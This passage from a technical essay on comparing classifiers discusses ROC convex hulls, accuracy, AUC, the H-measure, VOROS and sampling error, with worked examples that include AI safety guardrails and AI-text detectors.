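A scoring model's accuracy also depends on its threshold. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* points out that two classifiers can have identical ROC curves but different accuracies. This happens when their thresholds put them at different points on the curve. Something similar probably happened with Bradley's breast cancer data. The perceptron, a very simple neural network, was only 72.2% accurate, while all the other classifiers were above 90%. But it ranked 94.5% of positive-negative pairs correctly, within the others' range of 93.7% to 98.2%. A better threshold would probably have closed most of the gap in accuracy.

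This study provides only limited evidence against choosing classifiers by accuracy. Its datasets were small, with between 113 and 768 cases. The heart surgery dataset had only about 28 positives, so a single patient could change the TPR by more than three percentage points, and some of the curves may have crossed by chance. Accuracy also often led to a sensible choice. On four of the six datasets, the most accurate classifier also had the highest AUC, and Bradley found that the two measures mostly agreed, with the perceptron as the main exception.

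In the second study, *The Case against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms*, Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi (1998) used ten datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection that researchers often use to compare learning algorithms. Each dataset had at least 250 cases, and they left out any on which decision trees were at least 95% accurate. For nearly every dataset, they took the smallest class as the positives. They compared decision trees, bagged decision trees, naive Bayes and several versions of nearest neighbor, which classifies a case by the most similar cases in the training data. They averaged the ROC curves over ten splits of each dataset into training and test cases.

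Only one of the ten datasets, Vehicle, had an algorithm whose curve made up the whole hull. Very few of the 100 runs on individual splits had a clear winner either. Provost and colleagues concluded that the results "raise serious concerns" about using accuracy to compare classifiers.

A test set has only one ratio of negatives to positives, so comparing accuracies on it can identify the best classifier in only one range of m. As noted earlier, the Road dataset had two such ranges, and Satimage, the set of satellite images, had seven. The positives in Satimage were the smallest class, so its ratio was above 1, and comparing accuracies at that ratio could not have shown that naive Bayes was best for the lowest values of m.

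On CRX, the set of Japanese credit applications that Drummond and Holte also used, bagged trees were best for m up to 0.03 and from 0.06 to 2.06, and naive Bayes was best from 0.03 to 0.06 and above 2.06. Since 44.5% of the applications are positives, m for accuracy is about 1.25, so bagged trees are the most accurate. But naive Bayes is cheaper if approving a bad applicant costs more than about 1.65 times as much as rejecting a good one. A lender could easily face such costs, since approving a bad applicant can lose the whole loan, while rejecting a good one loses only the profit on it.

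However, a dataset can lack an overall winner even when a wrong choice would lose little. Provost and Fawcett acknowledge that some results were very close, and mention the datasets Adult and Waveform-21. Their definition of a winner is also strict, because an algorithm fails it if any other contributes even one corner to the hull. On CRX, for example, the range from 0.03 to 0.06 would have been enough to disqualify bagged trees, although few users are likely to need that range. In the smallest datasets, each of the ten test samples may have had only about 25 cases, so many of the crossings in single runs could be due to chance. The study is good evidence that the best algorithm often depended on m, but the number of datasets without a winner is weak evidence of how much money was at stake.

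Neither study did much to change what researchers reported. A decade later, Japkowicz wrote in *Classifier Evaluation* that the standard procedure, which included comparing accuracies, was still very popular despite repeated criticism. She suggested that researchers had ignored the criticisms because each appeared in isolation, or because they were inconvenient.

### Recent comparisons

Single scores are still common. Many chatbot developers now use guardrails, separate classifiers that flag harmful requests or responses, and usually compare them by F1, a score that combines precision and recall. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), for example, ranks its own guardrail first because its average F1 over six test sets is 83.63, against 83.57 for each of the two runners-up. That guardrail has the highest score on only two of the six sets.

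Guardrails with nearly the same score can make opposite kinds of errors. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guardrails on texts that included the reasoning a chatbot writes out before it answers. On this reasoning, WildGuard had an F1 of 59.6 and ShieldGemma-9B had 59.0. But WildGuard's miss rate on harmful texts was much higher than its false-alarm rate on safe ones, while the reverse was true of ShieldGemma.

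*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports a similar tie between two detectors of AI-written text, ImBD and Originality.ai, which both have an accuracy of 0.897. Originality.ai catches more of the AI-written texts but also wrongly flags more of the human ones. A university that wants to avoid false accusations might prefer ImBD, while a website trying to keep out machine-written spam might prefer Originality.ai.

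To compute a hull, we need both error rates for every classifier. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) report both rates for 15 guardrails, including their own, in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. One of their tests has 3,599 harmless and 2,756 harmful requests in Russian, many of them disguised by tricks such as typing in the wrong keyboard layout. Other guardrails dominate 11 of the 15 on this test. The table shows the remaining four, with accuracies and slopes calculated from the published rates.

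| Guardrail | FPR | TPR | Accuracy | Cheapest for m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 0.03 | 0.79 | 89.2% | 26 to 3 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 0.04 | 0.82 | 89.9% | only ties, at 3 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 0.05 | 0.85 | 90.7% | 3 to 0.25 |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.13 | 0.87 | 87.0% | 0.25 to 0.15 |

The test set has about 1.3 harmless requests for each harmful one, so m for accuracy is 1.3, and Qwen3Guard-8B is the most accurate guardrail. But harmful requests may be much rarer in ordinary use. Suppose they make up 1% of requests, and letting one through costs ten times as much as blocking a harmless one. Then m is 9.9. If blocking a harmless request costs 1, the errors on 10,000 requests would cost 507 with YuFeng-XGuard-8B and 645 with Qwen3Guard-8B, so choosing the more accurate guardrail would add 27% to the cost.

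The boundaries in the table are uncertain because the published rates have only two decimal places. The slope between YuFeng-XGuard-8B and Qwen3Guard-8B could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 7. YuFeng-XGuard-8B is still a better choice than Qwen3Guard-8B at a slope of 9.9, but rounding leaves some doubt about whether Qwen3Guard-4B would be better than both.

The test has other weaknesses as a guide to choosing a guardrail. Oblakov and colleagues built it and used it while developing HiveTraceGuard-Pro, so it may favor their own model. They ran each guardrail once and gave no confidence intervals for the differences. The hull also has different corners on the undisguised requests. Only SingGuard-2B and HiveTraceGuard-Pro are on it, and HiveTraceGuard-Pro dominates both YuFeng-XGuard-8B and Qwen3Guard-8B.

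Each guardrail here is also a single point, measured at its usual setting. With a stricter threshold, Qwen3Guard-8B might match YuFeng-XGuard-8B's low FPR while losing fewer true positives. But users often can't change the threshold. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails using measures that don't need scores, because many commercial services return only a verdict. Users of those services can only choose between fixed points.

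### The case for accuracy

The machine learning researcher John Langford discussed these questions with Provost and summarized the arguments on both sides in a blog post, *ROC vs. Accuracy vs. AROC*. He considers only problems where the goal is to classify cases rather than rank them, and gives several reasons to prefer accuracy.

Two of the arguments for accuracy are about simplicity, and both apply equally to expected cost. Each measure is a single number, which helps because most people have no time to study a comparison whose winner depends on the conditions. Both are also easy to understand, since anyone can see what one more mistake does to accuracy, and each extra miss raises expected cost by the cost of a miss. Expected cost takes more work because someone has to estimate the costs and class proportions. Using accuracy avoids that work by assuming values for them, and the result can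 be easy to misread, as with the 99% accuracy of a classifier that never raises an alarm.

Langford also argues that accuracy is statistically stable. If the test cases are independent draws from the population of interest, the likely error in the measured accuracy can be bounded using only the total number of cases. An ROC curve also requires a reasonable number of cases from each class.

Suppose we test J on 10,000 cases, of which 100 are positive. The standard error of its accuracy is only about 0.2 percentage points, while the standard error of its TPR is 5 points. Accuracy is more stable because it hardly depends on the positives. If J's TPR rose from 50% to 60%, its accuracy would rise by just 0.1 points, but if a miss costs 20, the total cost would fall by 200 from 1,495. A user with these costs needs to know the TPR, and a precise figure for accuracy does not make the estimate of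 TPR any more precise. The guarantee also assumes that the class proportions in use will match those in the test set. They often don't, which Langford himself lists as an argument for ROC curves.

He next argues that accuracy measures the decisions a classifier makes, while an ROC curve requires a ranking, which may take much more work to produce, and covers error costs that may never arise. This is a fair criticism of drawing a whole curve for a system whose threshold will never change. It has less force against the hull, which can use one point per classifier. The points for the 15 guardrails came from the same decisions as their accuracies. Accuracy also assumes equal error costs, which may be no more realistic than the other costs that the hull covers.

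Generality is a stronger argument for accuracy. Accuracy works with any number of classes and can easily be weighted to count some cases more than others, whereas ROC curves become difficult with as few as three. For a problem with many classes, accuracy or a weighted version of it may be the only practical choice.

With two classes, weighting can also correct the ranking. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, we can count each positive in the 1% test set 20 times. J's weighted accuracy is then 87.4%, and never raising an alarm scores 83.2%. These figures are 1 minus the normalized expected costs in the previous section, so the choice with the highest weighted accuracy also has the lowest expected cost. But the user has to know the cost ratio to choose the weight. If the ratio could be anywhere from 20 to 500, they would have to repeat the calculation across that range, which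 amounts to drawing part of a cost curve.

Langford thinks the best argument for ROC analysis is that it leads to systems with a "knob" for trading one kind of error against the other after they are built. He sees this as a reason to use models that produce scores, not a reason to stop comparing them by accuracy. He is largely right for a dataset like Vehicle, where bagged trees had the highest curve throughout, so a user could adapt to any change in m by moving the trees' threshold. Even there, comparing accuracies at the default thresholds might not have identified bagged trees as the best method. On Satimage, the best method changes with m, so a user who had kept only the most accurate model could adjust its threshold but could not switch to another method when that became the better choice.

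## Can a better single number replace the hull?

No single score can rank classifiers correctly for every user. In the running example, L has a lower expected cost than Q when m is above 0.5 and a higher one when m is below 0.5. A score gives each classifier one fixed number, so it ranks L and Q in the same order for everyone, and that order is wrong for some users. A score can rank two classifiers correctly for everyone only when one dominates the other, as L dominates M.

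Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, reach a similar conclusion by counting the entries in a confusion matrix that can vary freely. The matrix has four entries, but the test set fixes the numbers of positives and negatives, so only two are free. A score has to combine these two into one number, which can be done in many ways. When Hand and colleagues ranked four classifiers by ten different measures on two public datasets, the order changed radically from one measure to another.

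Each way of combining the two rates determines how many false alarms count as much as one miss, even if nobody chose that number. F1, for example, equals 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives). For a classifier with an F1 of f, one more miss lowers the score by about as much as (2 − f) ÷ f more false alarms, so the weight given to a miss depends on the classifier. On 1,000 cases with 100 positives, a miss counts as much as 2.9 false alarms for J, which has an F1 of 0.51, and twice as much, 5.8, for Q, which has an F1 of 0.29.

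### The area under the curve

The most popular alternative to accuracy is AUC, the area under the ROC curve. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...?*, estimated that more than 6,000 papers a year used AUC, including about half of all papers with ROC curves.

AUC has the advantage of requiring no threshold, costs or class proportions, so two researchers with the same scores will get the same number. It also has a simple meaning, the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative. Bradley recommended it over accuracy as a single measure. His breast cancer data show why, since the perceptron ranked patients well despite its low accuracy. AUC also makes finer distinctions than accuracy. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, AUC can take 2,501 values even without ties, while accuracy can take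 only 101.

If one ROC curve is above another everywhere, it also has the larger area, so the better model has the larger AUC. But Hand (2009) points out in *Measuring classifier performance* that when the curves cross, a model can have the larger AUC even if the other model is better at almost every threshold that anyone will use. He expects crossings to be common because researchers often improve a model in small steps, and so compare models with similar curves.

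AUC is even less informative for a classifier with only one point. Joining the point to (0,0) and (1,1) gives an area of (1 + TPR − FPR) ÷ 2, which is the classifier's accuracy when the classes are equally common. J, K, M and Q therefore tie at 0.725, as they did on accuracy, although only J and Q are on the hull.

The area under the hull of all five is 0.86. Provost and Fawcett note that no available classifier can have a larger AUC than the hybrid built from the hull, so even a user who cares only about AUC has no reason to prefer a single model.

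### Two rankers with the same area

Two rankers can have the same AUC but do well in different parts of the ranking, as in the earlier example of 100 cases, half of them positive. Ranker R puts 20 certain positives at the top, and ranker S puts 20 certain negatives at the bottom. Each orders its other 80 cases at random.

R's 20 certain positives are 40% of all positives, so its ROC curve rises from (0,0) to (0, 0.4) and then runs straight to (1,1). The area under it is (0.4 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.70. S ranks 40% of the negatives below every positive, so its curve runs straight from (0,0) to (0.6, 1) and then along the top to (1,1). Its area is (0.6 × 1 ÷ 2) + 0.4, which is also 0.70.

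The joint hull has corners at (0,0), (0, 0.4), (0.6, 1) and (1,1), and an area of 0.82. A ranking that used both sources of information would have this curve, with R's certain positives at the top, S's certain negatives at the bottom and the other 60 cases in between. The table shows the average number of positives that each ranking finds.

| Ranking | Top 20 cases | Top 50 cases | Top 80 cases | AUC |
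|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 20 | 31.25 | 42.5 | 0.70 |
| S | 12.5 | 31.25 | 50 | 0.70 |
| Combined | 20 | 35 | 50 | 0.82 |

R and S have the same AUC, although R is better for selecting fewer than 50 cases and S is better for selecting more. A researcher who saw only the AUCs might discard one of the rankers at random and lose the chance to combine them. If R recognized 21 positives instead of 20, its AUC would rise to 0.71, but it would still be the wrong choice for selecting 80 cases.

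### Hand's objection

Hand argued in 2009 that AUC has a more serious problem than the one caused by crossing curves. Suppose a user will learn the error costs only when the model goes into use, and will then choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost. One way to score the model in advance is to calculate that lowest cost for each cost ratio and average the results, giving more weight to likelier ratios.

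Hand showed that one set of weights turns this average into a simple function of AUC. If the two error costs add up to 1, and the ROC curve has no dents:

average lowest cost = 2 × share of positives × share of negatives × (1 − AUC)

To get these weights, we pick a case at random, set the threshold at its score and find the cost ratio that would make that threshold the best one. That ratio depends on the share of positives among cases with that score. The weight on each cost ratio is therefore the share of cases to which the model gives the matching score. A different model spreads its scores differently, so its AUC uses different weights.

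In R's ranking, the 80 randomly ordered cases include 30 positives and 50 negatives, so flagging them all costs the same as flagging none when a miss costs 5 and a false alarm costs 3. AUC puts 80% of R's weight on that ratio. The other 20% is where misses cost nothing, and R's lowest cost there is zero. In S's ranking, the 80 random cases include 50 positives and 30 negatives, so AUC puts 80% of S's weight on the reverse ratio, where a miss costs 3 and a false alarm costs 5. The table gives each ranker's lowest total cost on the 100 cases.

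| Ranker | Miss costs 5, false alarm costs 3 | Miss costs 3, false alarm costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| R | 150 | 90 |
| S | 90 | 150 |

AUC gives the left column 80% of the weight in R's average and the right column 80% of the weight in S's. The remaining 20% adds nothing to either average, since for S it falls where false alarms cost nothing and S's lowest cost is also zero. Both averages are therefore 0.8 × 150 = 120, a tie, even though one ranker has a much lower cost than the other under either pair of costs.

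Hand compares this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then comparing the numbers. How bad a miss is relative to a false alarm depends on the problem, not on the model someone uses. In one of his examples, two ROC curves both have an AUC of 0.75, but the weight AUC gives to the case where the two errors are equally serious is about 0.7 for one curve and zero for the other.

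### The H-measure

Hand's alternative, the H-measure, fixes the weights in advance. Let c be the cost of a miss as a share of the two error costs added together, so c is 0.5 when they are equal and 0.8 when a miss costs four times as much. The H-measure gives each value of c a weight of 6 × c × (1 − c), which statisticians call a Beta(2,2) distribution. The weight is greatest at 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends. Then:

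H = 1 − (the model's average lowest cost ÷ the average cost of the cheaper trivial policy)

H is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that ranks at random. Like expected cost, and unlike AUC, it depends on the class proportions.

Hand tested both measures on a small set of bank customers. One model used age, children, other dependents and phone ownership to predict whether each customer would turn out good or bad. It had an AUC of 0.567 and an H of 0.038. Another used home value, mortgage and other regular payments, and had an AUC of 0.591 and an H of 0.035. The second model is better by AUC, and the first is better by H. But both models were barely better than a trivial policy, and the gap of 0.003 in H could easily be due to chance. The two measures can therefore rank models differently, but this example doesn't show that the difference often matters.

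Using the same weights for every model makes the comparison fair, but those weights may not suit the user. R and S both have an H of 0.26 because the default weights are symmetric and the two rankers are mirror images. Hand suggests a Beta(4,2) distribution for users who think misses are probably worse than false alarms, which moves most of the weight to values of c above 0.5. With this information about costs, which the default leaves out, H is 0.16 for R and 0.34 for S.

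Hand admits that the default weights are arbitrary, but recommends reporting results with them even when a researcher has better ones, so that others can make comparisons. This works only if everyone uses the same default, and *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) soon proposed a different one.

### How will the user set the threshold?

*A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, 2011) accepts Hand's mathematics but rejects his assumption that users choose the threshold that minimizes cost. Many users have never heard of the convex hull, and the best threshold on one sample may not be the best on another.

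They consider a user who picks a case at random and sets the threshold at its score, whatever the costs turn out to be. If every value of c is equally likely and the classes are equally common, then:

expected cost = 1/4 + (1 − AUC) ÷ 2

The scale here is the same as for error rates, so a trivial policy has an expected cost of 1/2. The case and c are each chosen at random in the same way for every model, so AUC now measures all models on the same basis. R and S each have an expected cost of 0.40. This consistency depends on the user ignoring the costs when setting the threshold. Even a perfect ranking has an expected cost of 1/4, because a random threshold wastes much of the ranking's value.

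The two sides therefore disagree about whether the user chooses the threshold according to the costs. If the user always picks the threshold that minimizes cost, AUC weighs costs differently for different models. If the user ignores costs and uses the score of a randomly chosen case as the threshold, AUC is consistent across models.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos replied that the second kind of user does exist. In medical screening or fraud detection, staff may have time to check only a certain share of cases, so the threshold depends on their capacity and on how the other cases score. AUC is then consistent, but it treats every share as equally likely, from almost none to almost all. The hospital ward that could answer 150 alarms for its 1,000 patients would never plan to answer 900, so AUC would compare classifiers partly on shares that don't matter to the ward.

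*A Unified View of Performance Metrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2012) extended the argument to other measures by showing that several familiar scores are equivalent to expected cost under different rules for setting the threshold. All of these results except the one for accuracy assume that every value of c is equally likely.

| How the user sets the threshold | Matching score |
|---|---|
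| At a fixed score, such as 0.5 | Accuracy |
| At a random score, ignoring costs | Mean absolute error |
| By treating scores as probabilities and following the costs | Brier score |
| By flagging a random share of cases, ignoring costs | AUC |
| By flagging a share of cases equal to c | AUC |
| At the cheapest threshold for the costs | Area under the cost curve |

AUC appears twice because it also fits a user who flags more cases when misses are more costly. This user does better than one who flags a random share, but the rule is still strange because it ignores how common positives are. If a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, c is 0.8 and the user flags 80% of cases, even if only 1% are positive.

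Changing the rule can change which model is better. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared a naive Bayes model with a decision tree on the same test data. Lower values are better in every row except the first.

| Measure | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.791 | 0.671 |
| Brier score | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Expected cost, threshold fixed at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Expected cost, scores treated as probabilities | 0.328 | 0.231 |
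| Expected cost, share flagged equal to c | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Naive Bayes ranked the cases better than the tree, but its scores were poor probabilities. The tree is therefore the better choice for a user who treats the scores as probabilities, while naive Bayes has the lowest expected cost in the table if the user relies only on the order of the scores. Neither the AUCs nor the Brier scores alone could have shown this, because expected cost depends on both the model and the threshold rule.

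Flach and colleagues also object to the belief, which they found to be widespread in machine learning, that Hand had proved AUC useless. His objection applies to users who choose the threshold with the lowest cost. The hull is meant for these users, since its guarantee also assumes they choose that threshold. For them, Flach and colleagues recommend the area under the cost curve, which is the average lowest normalized cost when every value of x is equally likely. They point out that H is almost the same measure, except that it separates the error costs from the class proportions and replaces the equal weights with Beta(2,2) weights, which they consider no less arbitrary.

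### Averaging over uncertain costs

Many of these scores average over conditions that the user can't predict. The user may need a whole distribution of costs to compute the average, depending on when they have to choose.

Suppose that 1% of cases are positive, a false alarm costs 1, and a miss is equally likely to cost 20 or 500. If the user must choose one classifier before finding out which, only the average cost of a miss matters, because a classifier's expected cost increases linearly with the cost of a miss. The average is 260, so m is 99 ÷ 260 = 0.38, and Q is the best choice on the hull. In the earlier table, Q's total cost on 10,000 cases is 5,050 or 7,450, which averages 6,250, compared with 7,180 for L and 13,495 for J.

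A user who can wait until the cost of a miss is known will choose J if it is 20 and Q if it is 500. The total cost is then 1,495 or 7,450, for an average of 4,472.50. No single classifier has an average cost close to this, and the average cost of a miss isn't enough to calculate this figure. The H-measure and the area under the cost curve are averages of this second kind, so they suit a user who will learn the costs before setting the threshold.

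Ratigan and Cowen's VOROS, short for "volume over the ROC surface", is another score for this kind of user. It uses t, their version of m that runs from 0 to 1. For each value of t, it works as follows:

1. Draw the iso-performance line through each point on the model's ROC curve.
2. Measure the area of ROC space below each line. Every classifier in that area would cost more than the point on the line.
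3. Keep the largest area, which belongs to the cheapest threshold.

VOROS is the average of these areas over a range of t the user specifies. When t is 0.5, for example, L has a normalized cost of 0.20 and 92% of ROC space lies below its line.

At any one value of t, a larger area always means a lower cost. But a larger average area does not always mean a lower average cost, because area is not a linear function of cost. Suppose m is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. L and a classifier at (0, 0.60) both have an average normalized cost of 0.20, but L has an average area of 0.91 and the other has 0.90. L scores slightly higher on VOROS because its cost is the same at both values of m. A user who only wants to keep the average cost down should average the costs instead of the areas.

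### Partial VOROS

VOROS does not account for limits on precision or on the number of alarms. The partial VOROS of Ratigan and colleagues counts only the part of ROC space that meets both limits. For each t, it finds the lowest-cost permitted threshold and measures the permitted area below the iso-performance line through that threshold's point. It then averages these areas over the user's range of costs and divides by the total permitted area, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

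Ratigan and colleagues first used partial VOROS to reanalyze three warning scores for hospital patients, from a study of 362,926 stays in seven Connecticut hospitals. In 4.6% of the cases, the patient died or moved to intensive care within 24 hours. The original study had concluded that NEWS outperformed NEWS2 and the Rothman Index, but the three ROC curves cross. NEWS had the highest partial VOROS when staff could respond to more than about 5% of cases. Below that, NEWS2 was best if staff needed high precision, and the Rothman Index if they could accept lower precision.

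They also tested whether the score helps to choose a model. They trained more than 140 models to predict which patients would die in hospital, using two databases of intensive-care records, MIMIC-IV and eICU. They then used one set of patients to select a model by each of four scores and set its thresholds, and measured the cost on another set.

They did this under two sets of conditions. In the loose scenario, at least 15% of alarms had to be correct, staff could answer alarms for half the patients, and a miss cost six to nine times as much as a false alarm. In the strict scenario, at least half the alarms had to be correct, staff could answer alarms for a tenth of the patients, and a miss cost 20 to 40 times as much as a false alarm. The table gives the average normalized cost on the new patients.

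| Score used to select the model | MIMIC-IV, loose | MIMIC-IV, strict | eICU, loose | eICU, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOROS | 0.261 | 0.640 | 0.319 | 0.772 |
| AUC within the limits | 0.303 | 0.538 | 0.336 | 0.707 |
| Highest TPR within the limits | 0.302 | 0.538 | 0.336 | 0.707 |
| Partial VOROS | 0.261 | 0.538 | 0.319 | 0.707 |

Partial VOROS tied for the lowest cost in every column. According to the paper's text, it beat all three alternatives in the loose scenario on MIMIC-IV, but the printed costs show a tie with VOROS. The advantage of partial VOROS is that it did well in both scenarios, whereas VOROS did well only when the limits were loose and the two scores that ignore costs did well only when the limits were strict.

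The gains over the wrong score were worthwhile: 14% to 16% of the cost on MIMIC-IV and 5% to 8% on eICU. However, the selected models did not always meet the limits on new patients. In the strict scenario on eICU, the model chosen by partial VOROS met the precision limit on the patients used for selection but missed it on the others. Ratigan and colleagues suggest setting the limits slightly tighter than necessary.

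The paper recommends reporting partial VOROS instead of AUC, preferably beside an ROC plot with the limits drawn on it. It also warns against comparing values from datasets with different class proportions. Some researchers would instead use the area under the precision-recall curve for hospital alerts, because positives are rare, but Ratigan and colleagues cite two 2024 papers that refute the claim that this area is better than AUC for unbalanced data.

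### When is one number enough?

A user who knows the operating condition needs only one number, the expected cost. So does a user who must commit to one classifier before learning the condition, if they can estimate the average costs.

A score averaged over a range of conditions makes sense when the user can keep only one scoring model but can set its threshold later. For example, a company might have to choose one fraud model to install but be able to adjust the alarm rate each month. The range of costs should come from the company, which can also check whether a different range changes the order of the models. If it does, the choice depends on the range and the company needs better estimates. If the company can store several models, it doesn't need to choose just one, and the hull shows which ones to keep.

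AUC is the right number for at least one practical task. Suppose staff will eventually review every case, each review takes the same time, and they want to reach the positives early. The average number of negatives ahead of a positive is (1 − AUC) × the number of negatives, which is 15 for both R and S and 9 for the combined ranking. R and S really are equally good for this task, because the staff never stop partway down the list.

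Readers of a published comparison have many different operating conditions, so no choice of weights will suit them all. A single score can still give a quick summary, but readers can't recover the two error rates from it. Publishing the TPR and FPR at each threshold takes little extra space and lets each reader draw the hull and apply their own costs.

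## How much does sampling error affect the hull?

The published rates used to draw a hull are estimates. Each TPR comes from a limited number of positives and each FPR from a limited number of negatives, so another test set would move every point slightly. Provost and Fawcett acknowledge that their method assumes very good estimates of both rates.

The standard error of a measured TPR, which is roughly its typical distance from the true value, is √(TPR × (1 − TPR) ÷ number of positives). K has a TPR of 0.55 measured on 100 positives, so its standard error is about 0.05. K lies 0.05 below the hull, so the gap is no larger than the typical error in its TPR. A classifier with K's FPR and a true TPR of 0.62 would belong on the hull, but it would detect 55 or fewer of 100 positives about 9% of the time, so this evidence is too weak to discard K safely.

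### The hull favors lucky classifiers

Suppose 20 classifiers have the same FPR and a true TPR of 0.80, and their errors are independent. With 100 positives, each measured TPR has a standard error of 0.04. The highest of the 20 measured TPRs will on average be about 0.875, which is 1.87 standard errors too high, and the hull keeps that classifier. Its user would expect to miss 12.5% of positives but would miss 20%.

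Sampling error can make the hull look good even when every classifier is worthless. If 20 classifiers label cases by tossing a fair coin, and the test set has 100 positives and 100 negatives, the best will on average appear 0.13 above the diagonal.

The same bias affects every operating condition. For a given m, using the hull means picking the classifier with the highest measured TPR − m × FPR. Each measured value is correct on average, but the highest of several is too high on average, unless the same classifier scores highest on every test set. A reader made this point in a comment under *ROC vs. Accuracy vs. AROC*, comparing the hull to a pointwise maximum that would be unstable when the test set changed.

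The bias is usually smaller than in the example of 20 classifiers, because researchers tend to test all their classifiers on the same cases. If the positives happen to be easy, all the TPRs rise together, which gives no classifier an advantage over the others. If the correlation between any two measured TPRs is 0.75, the expected highest measured TPR falls from 0.875 to about 0.837.

Testing the classifiers on the same cases also makes the comparison between K and the hull more precise. Suppose L flags everything that K flags, and K flags everything that J flags. Then only the cases on which they disagree affect the gap between K and the line from J to L. With 100 positives and 900 negatives, the standard error of the gap is about 0.025, or half the gap. Testing each classifier on a separate set of that size would raise it to about 0.066. The published rates are the same either way, so a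 reader needs the individual labels to calculate the standard error.

### Why rare positives are a problem

Collecting more negatives helps little when positives are scarce. In the earlier example, J was tested on 10,000 cases, 100 of them positive, and the standard error was 0.05 for its TPR but only 0.002 for its FPR. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the error in the TPR alone gives J's total cost of 1,495 a standard error of 100.

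Rare positives also tend to make m large, which moves the best choice toward the steep left end of the ROC curve. A formula in Beare and Shi (2018), *An improved bootstrap test of density ratio ordering*, shows why this part is hard to measure. For large samples, the variance of a measured curve's height at a given FPR is approximately:

variance = TPR × (1 − TPR) ÷ number of positives + slope² × FPR × (1 − FPR) ÷ number of negatives

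The second term comes from the error in locating the threshold that gives this FPR. Where the curve is steep, a small error in FPR causes a large error in TPR.

For example, suppose a model catches 10% of positives at an FPR of 0.001, where its curve has a slope of 100. With 100 positives and 1,000 negatives, the standard error of the TPR is about 0.10, as large as the TPR itself, because a single false alarm determines the threshold. With 9,900 negatives, the standard error falls to about 0.04; sampling error in the 100 positives alone would make it 0.03. If 1% of cases are positive and both errors cost the same, the slope m is 99, so the user needs this part of the curve.

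More data may reduce sampling error only slowly. *When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?* (Shi, Wang and Ma, 2026) studies the lowest miss rate achievable at each FPR, which is the ideal ROC curve turned upside down. In the middle of the curve, halving the smallest difference that a test can detect takes about four times as many cases. Near an FPR of zero, the multiple depends on how steeply the curve starts. It is about 16 for one of the paper's example curves and higher for others.

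### Measuring the chosen points again

The simplest remedy for selection bias is to choose the hull's corners on one set of cases and measure them on another, as Scott, Niranjan and Prager did in their 1998 experiments. The user has to keep the original corners, because drawing a new hull from the second set would bring the bias back.

Choosing classifiers on one part of the data and measuring their rates on the other corrects the reported rates, but it leaves fewer positives for each step. With 200 positives, a researcher might choose with 100 and measure with the other 100, which makes the choice less reliable than if it had used all 200.

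Rink and Brannath (2022), in *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, propose measuring several promising models on the final set, picking the best, and correcting for the choice. They resample the final set many times, record the largest amount by which any model exceeds its usual performance in each resample, and use these amounts to lower the selected model's confidence bound. Because every resample includes all the models' predictions, the correction is smaller when the models make the same mistakes.

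In an example with 175 breast cancer cases, a single model chosen in advance had an accuracy of 96.0% and a lower confidence bound of 92.9%. When Rink and Brannath picked the best of six models, their bound was 92.8%, only 0.1 percentage points lower. A standard correction that treats the six results as independent gave a bound of 91.3%.

They also ran 5,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with final sets of 50 to 150 cases. Their bounds usually held at least as often as the intended 95%. Testing several models led to slightly better final choices, though the benefit shrank as the samples grew. The simulations covered accuracy and AUC, but the method also works for other measures that can weight cases differently, so it could be applied to expected cost at a given m.

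### Resampling the whole hull

The bootstrap, which Drummond and Holte used for cost curves, can also show how much the hull might change. The researcher resamples the positives and negatives separately, keeping all the classifiers' labels for each case together, and redraws the hull. After about 1,000 repeats, the researcher counts how often each classifier is a corner and how often it has the lowest cost at each m of interest.

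The bootstrap counts help identify classifiers whose place on the hull is unstable, but they are not reliable probabilities when classifiers are nearly tied. Suppose two classifiers have the same true cost. If we pick the one with the lower cost on the test set, that measured cost will underestimate the true cost on average. But if one classifier is well ahead on the test set by chance, it will also win in nearly every resample, so the bootstrap will show almost none of this bias.

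*Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* (2014) proves a general version of this. If the errors in the estimates are approximately normal in large samples, the standard bootstrap works for a quantity calculated from the estimates only if that quantity changes smoothly with them. A maximum has a kink where two candidates tie, and the hull has a kink wherever a point lies exactly on an edge. This would be a coincidence for a short list of classifiers, but if a scoring model's true curve has a straight stretch, every threshold along that stretch is tied.

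*Inconsistency of bootstrap* (2010) found that the standard bootstrap fails for the slope of a hull drawn over a cumulative distribution, which is constructed in the same way as the hull of an ROC curve. The bootstrap worked when the resamples were much smaller than the original sample, or when they were drawn from a smoothed version of the hull. *Inference for concave distribution functions under measurement error* (2026) also uses much smaller resamples to avoid this failure.

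Beare and Shi instead adapt the bootstrap to test whether a dent is real. They measure the distance between a curve and its hull, then check whether chance could have produced it if the true curve had no dents. An older test compared this distance with that of a random classifier, whose curve has large chance dents, so it could easily miss real dents in a good model's curve. Beare and Shi first estimate where the true curve is close to straight, and allow for chance dents only there. In their simulations, this sometimes made the test far better at detecting real dents in moderately sized samples. A researcher could run the test before reversing part of a model's ranking.

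### Averaging curves over folds

In cross-validation, a researcher splits the data into parts, called folds, and tests a model on each fold after training it on the others. This gives several ROC curves, which can be averaged in more than one way. Hogan and Adams (2023), in *On Averaging ROC Curves*, illustrate this with two simulated datasets. The first has 150 cases in each class, and the classes are easy to separate. The second has 75 in each, and the classes are harder to separate.

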